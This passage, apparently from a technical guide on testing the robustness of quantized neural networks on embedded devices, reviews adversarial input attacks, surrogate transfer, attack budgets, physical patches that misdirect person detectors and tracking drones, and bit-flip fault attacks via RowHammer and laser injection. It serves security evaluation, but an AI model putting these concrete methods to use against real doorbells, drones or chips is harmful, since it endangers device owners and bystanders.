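Rounding the output scores can still defeat the attack, which uses them to check whether each square helped. An improvement smaller than one output step leaves the scores unchanged, so if the model is very confident, hundreds of squares in a row may seem to do nothing. Costa and Pinto allowed an L∞ change of 0.015, nearly four pixel steps, so rounding the input would not have erased the squares.

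The Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only the model's final label. The Boundary Attack starts from a random image that the model gets wrong. It then makes small random moves and steps toward the original, keeping only images the model still gets wrong. GeoDA finds a point on the boundary between two classes, treats the boundary there as flat, and uses further queries to estimate which direction is the shortest way across. Both can take thousands of queries per image.

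Costa and Pinto tested ten attacks on three models in three number formats. They could run only ZOO, Square, Boundary and GeoDA directly on the integer versions. The table gives the accuracy left on CIFAR-10 after each attack and includes two variants of Square. The last column gives the 8-bit model's accuracy on images created by attacking the float model.

| Attack | Access | Float | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, images from the float model |
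|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Score | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, L2 | Score | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, L∞ | Score | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | Label-only | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Label-only | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

For all three score-based attacks, images made by attacking the float model fooled the 8-bit model more often than images made by attacking the 8-bit model directly. The same was true for the person detector and the coffee-disease model. This is clear evidence of masking. The L∞ Square images from the float model obeyed the same limit of 0.015, so the direct attack missed images within that limit that fool the 8-bit model.

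The label-only attacks show the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10 because they ignore the scores, but their low accuracy figures come with larger changes to the images. The Boundary Attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.19 on the float model and 1.38 on the 8-bit model, about seven times as much. A fair comparison with Square would count only the Boundary images that stay within Square's limit.

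Costa and Pinto's own transfer results cast doubt on their view that the larger distances show images lie farther from the decision boundary in an 8-bit model. The C&W-L∞ images from the float model had an average L2 change of only 0.26 but reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 5.6%, so changes much smaller than 1.38 were enough for most images. On the coffee model, the Boundary Attack's changes averaged 25.56, while those of the C&W-L∞ images averaged 2.42 and reduced accuracy to 3.3%. Costa and Pinto stopped the Boundary Attack after 500 iterations, which may have been too few for it to get close to the original images.

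Neither label-only attack changed the person detector's accuracy in any of the three formats. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute this to the simple boundary of a two-class model. But images that Costa and Pinto made with AutoAttack on the float detector reduced the 8-bit detector's accuracy to 2.2%, so the detector was easy to fool and the two label-only attacks had failed to work on it.

### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

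A transfer attack avoids gradient masking because it uses the gradient of a different model, called the surrogate. With full access, the obvious surrogate is the float model that was quantized to produce the target.

Many standard attacks stop as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image, and such images often fail to fool the target. For example, Costa and Pinto tested JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to the most influential input values. On CIFAR-10, its largest change per image averaged 0.20, or 51 pixel steps, far too much for rounding to erase. The float model misclassified every attacked image, but the 8-bit model still classified 34.0% correctly.

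The remedy is to push the image further past the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) has a setting for this. It minimizes:

distance(x, x′) + c × max(z_true − z_other, −κ)

Here z_true is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the largest logit among the other classes, and c balances the two goals. With κ = 0, pushing the input past the decision boundary does not improve the attack's objective. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the wrong class leads by κ, so a small shift in the boundary no longer restores the correct classification.

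Costa and Pinto also explain poor transfer by differences in the gradients. They converted the integer models back to floating point and compared their gradients with those of the original float models. On CIFAR-10 and the person detector the cosine similarity was 0.00, so the gradients were at right angles. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that AutoAttack and C&W-L∞ images succeeded on the same models, since both attacks follow the float model's gradient. When a prediction is confident, the gradient may be so close to zero that numerical error determines its direction.

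A label-only attacker has no float model and must train a surrogate. Huckelberry and colleagues used a method called Copycat CNN to do this. They trained two pretrained image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV1, for 10 more rounds on 50,000 labels from the target. On CIFAR-10, the copies agreed with the target on 82.7% and 83.8% of images.

These copies were good enough. With a limit of 8/255, the attacks had the following effect:

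| Task | Attack on the surrogate | 8-bit accuracy before and after | Float accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.3% → 38.0% | 84.8% → 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85.3% → 50.0% | 84.8% → 51.1% |
| Visual Wake Words | PGD | 86.1% → 75.7% | 86.5% → 74.4% |
| Visual Wake Words | FGSM | 86.1% → 73.4% | 86.5% → 75.5% |

In the table, the 8-bit and float models lost almost the same amount of accuracy, so quantization neither protected the model nor made it noticeably weaker. This does not fully support Huckelberry and colleagues' conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The surrogate attack compares well on 8-bit models because masking makes the score-based attacks less effective. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for those score-based attacks from Costa and Pinto, who used different limits.

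The surrogate attack was much less effective on the person detector. The surrogates agreed with the detector on 79.4% to 82.1% of images but classified only 70% to 72% correctly, compared with 85.6% for the detector. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers give the surrogate less to learn from. A better surrogate would probably have done more damage, since the detector in Costa and Pinto's study did badly against attack images generated from its own float version.

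### What remains of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that researchers run together without tuning them by hand. Three of them need a gradient.

| Part | Method | Can it run directly on the integer model? |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD that halves its step size when the loss stops rising steadily | No, it needs a gradient |
| APGD with difference-of-logits-ratio loss | The same, with a loss meant to avoid saturated probabilities | No, it needs a gradient |
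| FAB | An improved DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary | No, it needs a gradient |
| Square Attack | Random search using scores | Yes, but rounded scores weaken it |

A tester who connects AutoAttack to an integer interpreter can therefore use at most its Square Attack. If the device returns only a label, none of AutoAttack's four attacks can run as intended. All four work on a simulated model with a straight-through estimator, or on the float model to prepare a transfer attack.

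Costa and Pinto took the second route. Their limit was 0.004, about one pixel step, for CIFAR-10 and the person detector, and 0.009, a little over two steps, for the coffee-disease model. The attack images reduced the accuracy of the 8-bit versions of their three models to between 2.2% and 9.8%. They adapted the original AutoAttack code because the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used attack library, differs significantly from it. A report that names AutoAttack therefore needs to state which code was used, which of the four parts ran, and on which version of the model.

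Even the full set can miss weaknesses. Gupta and Ajanthan found that a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations had 6.3% accuracy under APGD and 21.5% under Square, but almost zero under PGD with rescaled logits. Costa and Pinto trained one CIFAR-10 float model with defensive distillation, which smooths a model's output probabilities. Its accuracy was 65.1% under AutoAttack but 0% under C&W-L∞.

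### When full access does worse than no access

In 2018 Rakin and colleagues proposed quantized activations as a defence. They passed each activation through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, before rounding it. Lin and colleagues rebuilt the defence with 2-bit activations and compared it with a full-precision model and a model using ReLU6, a more common activation function that clips values between 0 and 6. All three models were trained on adversarial examples. The transfer attack used adversarial images crafted against a separately trained network.

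| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD with full access | PGD transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| Tanh, 2-bit | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| ReLU6, 2-bit | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The tanh-quantized model's robust accuracy is at most 61.6%, which is its accuracy under the transfer attack. Its accuracy under the full-access attack was higher, at 71.0%, compared with 50.5% for the full-precision model. A full-access attack that works properly should lower accuracy at least as much as a transfer attack, because an attacker who knows the whole model can still use the transferred images. The full-access attack therefore missed many images that fool the quantized model.

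The tanh function probably caused the reversal. Its slope is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, so the gradient shrinks at each layer where activations are large. The ReLU6 model used the same number of bits and did not show this reversal.

Lin and colleagues found an even larger reversal in an unquantized network trained on FGSM images. It kept 94.2% accuracy against FGSM with full access, because training had made its gradient useless to that particular attack, but only 51.7% against adversarial images made with another network.

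### Checks before reporting a result

The checks below start with the cheapest. Each can reveal a weak attack, but passing any one of them proves little.

1. **Attack the float model first.** If the attack can't break an undefended float model, its result on the 8-bit model means nothing. ZOO left Costa and Pinto's float coffee model with 92% accuracy, so its 97% on the 8-bit version is no evidence of robustness.

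2. **Look at what the attack changed.** Count the images that came back unaltered and the share of zeros in the gradient. If accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy to the last decimal, the attack has probably not worked.

3. **Compare it with random noise.** Add random noise with the same limit. Lin and colleagues did this on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.8%. At a limit of 8/255, noise left 91% accuracy, FGSM 39% and PGD 1%. An attack that barely beats noise isn't using any information about the model.

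4. **Use more steps and more random starts.** If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, it stopped too early. If accuracy levels off well above zero, either the model resists the attack or the gradient has become useless. In Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks, extra steps brought no improvement although rescaled logits reduced accuracy to zero.

5. **Raise the limit until accuracy reaches zero.** With a limit of half the colour range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no model can then beat guessing on a balanced test set. With the full range, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should reach zero. For 8-bit models it makes sense to raise the limit in whole input steps, because Costa and Pinto found that accuracy on two of their tasks fell in sudden drops. Gupta and Ajanthan's networks passed this check despite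 their masked gradients, which they attribute to PGD's random start.

6. **Compare levels of access.** Run a transfer attack alongside the full-access one, with the same limit. If the transfer attack does more damage, the full-access attack needs repair.

7. **Combine several kinds of attack, image by image.** A sensible minimum is a gradient attack on the simulated model, a score-based attack, a label-only attack and a transfer attack from the float model. An image counts as robust only if the deployed model classifies it correctly under all of them:

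robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ

Here n is the number of test images, and cᵢₐ is 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The combined accuracy can't be calculated from the average accuracy under each attack. If two attacks each leave 40% accuracy, the combined accuracy is 40% when the model classifies the same images correctly under both attacks, and 0% when it classifies no image correctly under both.

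## Setting the attack budget from the device's limits

A model's measured robustness depends on the attack budget, which includes how many queries the attacker can make and how much they can change the input. Testers often copy these limits from earlier studies. For an embedded product, they can work out a budget from the device, starting with how fast it responds, how often its sensor delivers an input, and how long an attacker could have access to it.

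These limits apply only to what the attacker does on the device. Someone who queries a doorbell has to wait for its camera and processor. But training a surrogate model and running PGD for 1,000 steps on a simulated model both happen on the attacker's own computer, so a slow microcontroller doesn't delay them. A tester should therefore limit queries to the device but allow generous computation elsewhere.

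### How long the queries take

If the camera copies the next frame into memory while the network is still working on the last one, the slower of the two sets the pace:

time on the device = number of queries × max(inference time, sensor interval)

If the firmware waits for the network before taking the next picture, the two times are added together instead. The inference time has to cover the whole cycle. Millar and colleagues point out that most benchmarks of small accelerators time only the network and leave out starting the accelerator, moving data in and out of memory, and the main processor's share of the work.

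Huckelberry and colleagues estimate how many hours two attacks would take on their three boards. They measured the average time per query over 1,000 queries and multiplied it by the number of queries, so they did not time full runs. The table shows their estimates for the CIFAR-10 model. The time per query is the hours divided by the number of queries.

| Board | Time per query | Surrogate attack, 50,000 queries | Square Attack, L∞, 1 million queries | Square Attack, L2, 2 million queries |
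|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 0.244 s | 3.4 hours | 67.8 hours | 135.6 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 0.127 s | 1.8 hours | 35.3 hours | 70.6 hours |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.033 s | 0.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 18.5 hours |

The Square Attack times are for 1,000 images. Huckelberry's team adopted Costa and Pinto's settings, which allowed up to 2,000 iterations per image for L2 and 1,000 for L∞, with one query per iteration. At 30 queries a second, 18.5 hours allows just under 2 million queries, or about 2,000 per image.

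On the fastest board, the camera's rate of 30 frames a second limits how quickly the attacker can make queries. The person detector and the CIFAR-10 model therefore take equally long per query on that board, although the person detector is faster on the other two. A faster processor would not help the attacker there, but replacing the camera with a circuit that imitates it might, if the firmware accepts frames at a higher rate.

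The published L2 time for the person detector on the slowest board, 87.8 hours, implies 2,000 iterations per image, but Costa and Pinto used 1,000 for that task, which would take 43.9 hours. The claim that Square is 30.8 times slower than the surrogate attack on the person detector is also based on a CIFAR-10 time by mistake. With the right time, the ratio is about 20.

The same formula gives very different budgets for other products. At the speed Yadav measured on an RP2040, 50,000 queries would take 25 hours. A keyword spotter that needs a one-second recording for each query would take 14 hours, however fast its processor is. A battery-powered camera that wakes every ten seconds would need almost six days, unless the attacker can keep it awake.

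### One-time and per-image costs

The surrogate attack pays for its 50,000 queries once. After that, the attacker can alter as many images as they like without touching the device. The Square Attack starts again with every image. The number of images at which the two cost the same is:

break-even = one-time queries / queries per image

With 2,000 queries per image, Square takes less time on the device than a surrogate only if the attacker has fewer than 25 images to alter. The L∞ version uses 1,000 queries per image, which raises the break-even point to 50 images.

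Both figures assume that Square uses its full allowance on every image, but it stops as soon as it succeeds. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 model still classified 67.8% of the images correctly after the L2 attack, so the attack must have used all 2,000 queries on those images. The average is therefore at least 1,356 queries, and the break-even is at most 37 images. The 1,000 images would take between 92 and 135.6 hours on the slowest board.

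This comparison covers only time, and Square isn't an option on a device that returns no class scores.

Label-only attacks need the most queries per image. If the Boundary Attack needs 5,000 queries, one image takes 20 minutes on the slowest board and 1,000 images take two weeks. That may be too long for a large experiment, but an attacker who needs only one altered photograph to open a lock can wait 20 minutes. A budget based on the time needed to attack a whole test set would exclude this attack. Reports should therefore give the number of one-time queries and the number of queries per input separately.

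### How large a change to allow

Huckelberry and colleagues chose 8/255 because it is a common limit in robustness benchmarks and keeps the change hard to see. How much visibility matters depends on whether anyone looks at the image, and many embedded cameras send their frames straight to the network without anyone seeing them.

An attacker who feeds images directly into the hardware can replace the picture completely. They could send the doorbell a photograph of an empty porch while a burglar stands in front of it, and a test that limits changes to 8/255 would not cover that attack. The test would still be a useful measure of the model's sensitivity, but a small limit is a sensible description of the attacker only if a person or another system checks the images.

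The limit doesn't fit a sticker either, because a sticker can change the pixels it covers by any amount but doesn't change the rest of the image. The natural limits for a sticker are its area and where the attacker can put it. For a sound, the natural limits are its length and its loudness at the microphone. For example, a tester could allow a 10 cm square on a jacket, or a sound no louder than normal conversation at one metre.

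Costa and Pinto set each attack's limits with the aim of pushing the float model's accuracy below random guessing, then reused those settings on the integer models. They chose this method partly because the attacks minimize different measures of change, which makes a common limit hard to set. The method is convenient for comparing number formats, but it does not show whether a real attacker could make the required changes to the input.

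### Data, spare devices and lockouts

An attacker who trains a surrogate needs images as well as time. Huckelberry and colleagues queried the target with its own training images and argue that an attacker could find similar ones in public datasets. That is plausible for a person detector, but much less so for a camera that inspects one factory's parts. A tester can measure how much the choice of images matters by training three surrogates with the same number of queries: one on the original training images, one on a public dataset for the same task, and one on unrelated images.

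The budget should state how many scenes, people or speakers the data contains, as well as the number of images. At 30 frames a second, a camera collects 50,000 images in 28 minutes, but most of them will be nearly identical.

Because units of a product usually share one model, ten boards could split the 135.6 hours of Square Attack queries and finish in under 14 hours. Spare units also let the attacker risk fault attacks that may destroy the chip. But if the model adapts to its owner, as in a face lock, a shop-bought copy doesn't contain the victim's enrolled face.

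Lockouts slow down queries. If the device pauses after every k attempts, the total becomes:

time = queries × time per query + (queries / k) × pause

A 30-second pause after every five attempts would add 83 hours to an attack of 50,000 queries. The attacker may be able to avoid the pauses by resetting the device, so the tester should try this before counting the lockout as protection.

Queries can also alert the device's owner. Attacking a networked doorbell might send its owner thousands of notifications, but an attacker can buy the same model and keep it offline. The budget therefore needs separate time limits for the attacker's own device and the victim's. An attacker may spend months developing an attack on their own device, then need only a few seconds at the victim's.

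### Getting the change through the sensor

Huckelberry and colleagues injected images directly by programming a microcontroller to imitate the camera's interface and pass on images from a computer. Every pixel arrived exactly as the attack software had calculated it.

A printed pattern changes much more than an injected input before it reaches the model. The printer's colours, the lighting, the viewing angle, the lens, the camera's exposure control and the firmware's resizing all alter it. The loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone likewise alter sound. An attack that works perfectly by injection can fail completely when printed or played aloud, so a tester can't use an injection result as the success rate of a sticker.

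Low resolution is a particular problem for attacks on small devices. In a simple pinhole model of a camera, an object's width in pixels is:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

A camera with a 60-degree field of view and a 96-pixel-wide image has a focal length of about 83 pixels. A patch 20 cm wide covers 17 pixels at 1 m, but fewer than six at 3 m, where the camera can't resolve fine detail in the pattern. Patch tests with a 4K phone camera therefore don't show how a patch would affect a doorbell model with a 96 × 96 input.

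The formula also helps with scaled-down tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports close to 80% success for printed attacks made with full access to a traffic-sign classifier, but the signs were small enough to fit on A4 paper. A sign 20 cm wide at 2 m covers the same number of pixels as a 60 cm sign at 6 m, so reports of such tests need to give both the size and the distance.

Other ways of delivering a visual attack have their own limits. A projector needs a suitable surface and not too much daylight, and a television screen is awkward to carry.

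### Preparing a pattern for many conditions

An attacker can't control exactly how the camera will see a pattern. Expectation over transformation deals with this by optimizing the pattern's average effect over many simulated views. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used it for a printed umbrella that deceives drones programmed to follow a person. Their objective, in slightly simplified notation, is:

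minimize over A: E[ Σₖ wₖ × Lₖ(t(A)) ], with t drawn at random from T

Here A is the pattern, T is the set of possible conditions, and t(A) is the pattern as the camera would capture it under one of those conditions. Each L measures how far the attack is from one of its goals, w is the weight of that goal, and E is the average over the conditions.

Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 0.9 from the side, and another has a loss of 0.3 from both. If the two views are equally likely, the average losses are 0.5 and 0.3, so the method selects the second pattern even though it is worse from straight ahead. In practice, the software samples random conditions at each step, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern.

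Xie and colleagues varied the horizontal and vertical viewing angles by up to 5 degrees and rotated the umbrella by up to 20 degrees. They also changed the brightness, contrast and colours and added noise. To keep the pattern physically realizable, they included a term that penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

These ranges belong in the attack budget. If a pattern prepared for angles of up to 5 degrees fails at 30, the tester may have prepared it badly. For a microcontroller, the simulated conditions should include the firmware's cropping, resizing and input rounding, with the straight-through estimator supplying a gradient for the rounding.

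It also helps to optimize the patch on the deployed weights. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), which targets the quantized network of a small drone, a patch optimized with the quantized weights was 12% more effective than one optimized with the float weights. Patches optimized on a different network can still work. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports high success rates for patches transferred between quantized networks.

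The same idea works for sound. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) simulated playback, echoes and recording while optimizing the sound.

### A visual test: the umbrella and the drone

A tracking drone draws a box around the person it follows and moves to keep the box the same size. The pattern on the umbrella makes the tracker lock onto a small part of it, so the box shrinks. The drone responds as if the person were walking away and flies closer.

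Xie and colleagues first tested the pattern on video. They measured the share of frames in which the tracker confidently placed a small box inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of thresholds. Their full method, which also simulates the drone's approach, scored 53.6% on average across four trackers, compared with 33.9% without the simulation. An umbrella with an ordinary photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0%, so the 33.9% is not evidence that the optimization worked without the simulation.

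They then built a drone with a 640 × 480 camera. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box returned to its original size. The team then measured the remaining distance. They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m, with the same person and place as in the training videos.

| Final distance | With the approach simulation (two trackers) | Without it (four trackers) |
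|---|---|---|
| 9 m or less, in range of a net gun | 100% | 100% |
| 6 m or less, in range of a light attack on the camera | 100% | 100% on three, 85.7% on one |
| 0.5 m or less, close enough to crash | 100% | 0% |

Some runs started within 9 m and would have counted as successes without any attack, so the results for 9 m are weaker evidence than they look. The crash results are much more informative, since every run started at least 6 m away. They show a clear benefit from simulating the approach. But with seven successes in seven runs, the true success rate could be as low as 65% at 95% confidence. The tests also leave out wind, vibration and flight-control delay, because the drone was carried rather than flown.

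Xie and colleagues also attacked three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI NEO and HoverAir X1, without access to their models. Some of the attacks ended with the drone captured or crashed. In one, the DJI Mini 4 Pro flew towards the attacker at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5 metres a second. These attacks are stronger evidence about finished products than the hand-carried test, because the drones used their own cameras, software and flight controls.

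The high success rates achieved with full access drop when the attacker doesn't know the tracker. In the video tests, patterns from the full method scored 4.0% on average when transferred to a different tracker, while the simpler patterns, one of which looks roughly like a standing person, scored 13.1%. An attacker who doesn't know the model may do better with the simpler patterns, even though they were weaker under full access.

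### An audio test: the loudspeaker and the phone

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested altered speech by playing 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recording them on smartphones indoors. A speech recognizer then transcribed the recordings. The measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

Unaltered speech played the same way had a word error rate of 7.45%, compared with 78.23% for the attacked speech. The playback and recording therefore explain only a small part of the errors. The phone always faced the loudspeaker and the volume stayed fixed. The experiment did not vary the distance or compare different rooms, so it doesn't establish how far away the attack works. A high error rate also doesn't show that an attacker can make the device recognize a chosen command.

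The target here was a full speech recognizer, much larger than the keyword spotters on microcontrollers. *Adversarial Music* (2019) attacked a target closer to an embedded one, the wake-word detector of a commercial voice assistant. The attack sound was disguised as music and prepared on another model, and it worked over the air.

*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) provides better evidence for distances on actual products. It reports tests of inaudible commands on twelve phones and smart devices, with ranges of more than 4 m in four scenarios. It counts a distance as within range if at least half the attempts succeed, so up to half can fail at the reported range. This kind of attack typically exploits the microphone, which turns ultrasound into an ordinary-sounding command. The model then recognizes the command correctly, so making the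 model more robust would not help.

### Choosing conditions and controls

Physical tests often report a few successes and leave out the conditions in which the attack failed. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes this and proposes a fixed set-up in which every patch gets an average detection score. Unlike a count of successes, an average score also shows when a patch nearly worked.

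A pattern's position can matter as much as its design. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes an attack on stop-sign detection that depends on a separate trigger near the sign. Its success rate fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away, and the effect became negligible beyond 30 cm.

Testing across a grid of conditions shows such limits, but each cell needs enough trials. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers 30 types of patch, five light levels, three distances from 3 to 9 m and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. It uses 540 frames, or 18 per patch if they are evenly divided. Light level and distance alone make 15 combinations for each patch, so most angles can have little or no data.

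*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and reports the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 m. Even with 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. Taking more frames from the same video doesn't solve this, because the frames aren't independent trials. A ten-second clip may contain 600 frames that show almost the same scene.

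Audio tests need the same care. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) specifies three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300, three recording devices, a distance of 0.3 m and an angle of 90 degrees. These details make the test easy to repeat, but the recordings come from a soundproof studio, so the results may not hold in an ordinary room such as a kitchen.

The most useful control is the same object without the attack. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), with the same car, phone, person and road in both runs, a detector found a pedestrian holding blank paper with more than 90% confidence but missed them when they held the printed patch. For sound, the tester should play the unaltered recording and also ordinary noise at the same volume. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which tests sounds meant to stop voice assistants from transcribing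 private speech, notes that some competing methods produced no transcript mainly because their audio was so noisy.

The same study used only 10 examples per method and recorded the best result for each. Picking the best of several attempts can greatly inflate a success rate. An attack that works 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. The best result is a fair measure only if the attacker can make five attempts, in which case the budget should include all five.

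### Three attacker profiles

The table gives three example budgets, based on these limits, for a doorbell with a person detector. The query counts use the slowest board's CIFAR-10 time of 0.244 seconds and the camera's limit of 30 frames a second. A tester should replace both figures with measurements from the product. The passer-by sees one reaction every five seconds. Someone with the laboratory's equipment can also attack the weights and measure power, so the tester needs separate budgets for faults and recordings.

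A laboratory can develop and publish a pattern, and a passer-by can print it without understanding how it works. A test of the passer-by profile should therefore include the best pattern the laboratory produced.

| Budget item | Passer-by | Owner of one unit | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stands in front of the victim's device | Opens a shop-bought unit and replaces its camera signal | Opens ten units and may read out the firmware |
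| Time | 10 minutes | One week | One month |
| Queries | 120 | 2.5 to 18 million | 106 to 778 million |
| Knowledge | Whether the doorbell reacts | Final decision; scores if the device exposes them | Full model if the readout succeeds |
| Data | A few photographs of the scene | Public images of people | Public images plus thousands of frames from the same camera type |
| Allowed change | A printed sheet or piece of clothing | Any digital image for queries; a printed pattern at the victim's door | Any digital image for queries; a printed pattern at the victim's door |
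| Main tests | Printed patterns at several distances, angles and light levels | Surrogate and label-only attacks, then a printed pattern | Full-access attacks on the deployed weights, then a printed pattern |

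## Faults in stored weights and running code

An attacker who has opened a device can disturb its chip so that it reads a wrong weight or skips an instruction, without altering what the camera sees. Hardware engineers call such an error a fault. To measure how well a product resists deliberate faults, an evaluator must specify which errors the attacker can cause (the fault model) and how many (the fault budget). Results for one fault model may not hold for another.

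### Choosing which bits to change

An input attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone. A weight attack does the reverse:

maximize over W′: Σᵢ L(M(xᵢ; W′), yᵢ)
subject to HD(W′, W) ≤ S

W is the original weights and W′ the weights after the attack. M is the network, and L is its loss on input xᵢ, whose correct answer is yᵢ. HD is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which W and W′ differ. S is the fault budget, which limits the attack much as ε limits the change to an image. The network uses the same altered weights for every input, so this attack lowers accuracy in general rather than targeting one person's face.

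Trying every combination of bits is hopeless. A network with 50,000 8-bit weights has 400,000 bits, and there are nearly 10²⁶ ways to choose five of them. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced a much faster search, which treats each bit as a number with its own gradient. An 8-bit weight consists of eight bits, b₇ to b₀:

integer = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + b₀

The gradient for one bit is therefore the weight's gradient multiplied by the scale and the bit's place value. Suppose the scale is 0.01, the weight is stored as the integer 5, and its gradient is −2. The gradient for b₇ is then −2 × 0.01 × (−128) = 2.56. This bit is 0, so setting it to 1, which changes the stored integer to −123, should raise the loss by about 2.56. The gradient for b₆ is −1.28, so setting that bit should lower the loss.

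The Bit-Flip Attack repeats four steps:

1. Run a small sample of inputs and calculate the gradient for every weight bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, record the new loss, and restore the bit.
3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.
4. Start again with the altered network, until accuracy reaches the target or the flips run out.

The trial flips in step 2 are necessary because a gradient accurately predicts the effect of only small weight changes, and a flip can change a weight from 5 to −123. The sample needs no labels because the attack can use the network's own answers from before the first flip. Rakin and colleagues rounded only the weights, so they had a usable gradient. To get one for a fully integer model, the evaluator needs a simulated version that uses the straight-through estimator.

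The results made weight attacks a separate research field. Flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance level. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A floating-point network is far easier to break, because flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit network, a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, but the combined effect of well-chosen flips can still be large. Rakin and colleagues found that the number of flips needed did not clearly depend on whether the weights had 4, 6 or 8 bits.

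An attacker may not need real images to find which bits to flip. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) used artificial images generated to match the statistics in the network's batch-normalization layers. Flipping four bits reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.96% to 13.94%. Converters for microcontrollers usually merge those layers into the convolutions, so an attacker who has only the deployed model might lack the statistics.

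### Flips in DRAM and forced bits in flash

The search above allows any bit to flip in either direction, which is more freedom than the usual physical methods give.

RowHammer flips bits in DRAM, the main memory of PCs and servers, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. When a program accesses neighbouring rows of memory very rapidly, the charge leaks faster, and the bit may flip before the memory refreshes it. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used this method on real machines. The attacker knows the weights and runs an ordinary program on the same computer as the network. The attacker scans the memory for cells that can flip, looks for damaging weight bits that would fit those cells, and gets the operating system to place the model there. Between 2 and 24 flips were enough to reduce the accuracy of 12 network architectures to near chance, and the attack took minutes. Unplanned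 extra flips reduced the damage, so the attacker had to flip exactly the chosen bits.

Little of this applies to a typical microcontroller, which keeps its weights in flash memory and has no DRAM. It also usually runs no other user's programs and has no operating system that moves blocks of memory. The flip counts from DeepHammer are relevant to a larger embedded board that runs Linux from DRAM, if the attacker can run a program on it.

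*Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) used a laser to cause faults in reads from flash memory. A pulse that hits a memory cell while the processor reads it adds a small current, which makes the chip read the bit as 1. If the bit is already 1, the reading doesn't change. The stored value stays intact, so the next inference is normal unless the attacker fires again.

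| | Flip in DRAM by RowHammer | Forced 1 during a flash read |
|---|---|---|
| Typical target | PC, server or larger embedded board | Microcontroller |
| Access | A program on the same machine | The opened chip and a laser |
| Direction | Depends on the vulnerable cell | 0 to 1 only |
| Duration | Usually lost after a restart | One read |
| Reachable bits | Cells that happen to be vulnerable | One bit position in every fourth weight, for each laser spot |
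| Top bit of a weight of 5 | Can become −123 | Becomes −123 |
| Top bit of a weight of −5 | Can become 123 | No change |

The limit on position comes from the memory layout. This flash delivers 32 bits at a time, or four 8-bit weights, and a laser spot affects the same bit position in every group. During one inference the attacker can reach, for example, the top bits of the first, fifth and ninth weights, but not those of the weights in between. A simulation that ignores these limits will flip bits that the laser can't change.

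### A laser test on a microcontroller

Dumont and colleagues tested an ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller running a small classifier for handwritten digits. The network takes 50 numbers calculated from each image and has one hidden layer of 10 neurons. Its 620 weights take up 4,960 bits, and its accuracy is 92%.

In a first experiment they fired the laser at every weight the processor read, and moved it step by step across the memory. The largest drop in accuracy, 65.5%, took only 25 forced bits. Firing at every weight may be impractical with a larger network, so they adapted the Bit-Flip Attack to the laser. For each combination of bit position and place within the group of four weights, the simulation did the following:

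1. Rank all bits by their gradient.
2. Discard bits that are already 1 and bits outside the laser's reach.
3. Force the best remaining bit to 1 in the simulated network.
4. Repeat, up to a budget of 20 bits.

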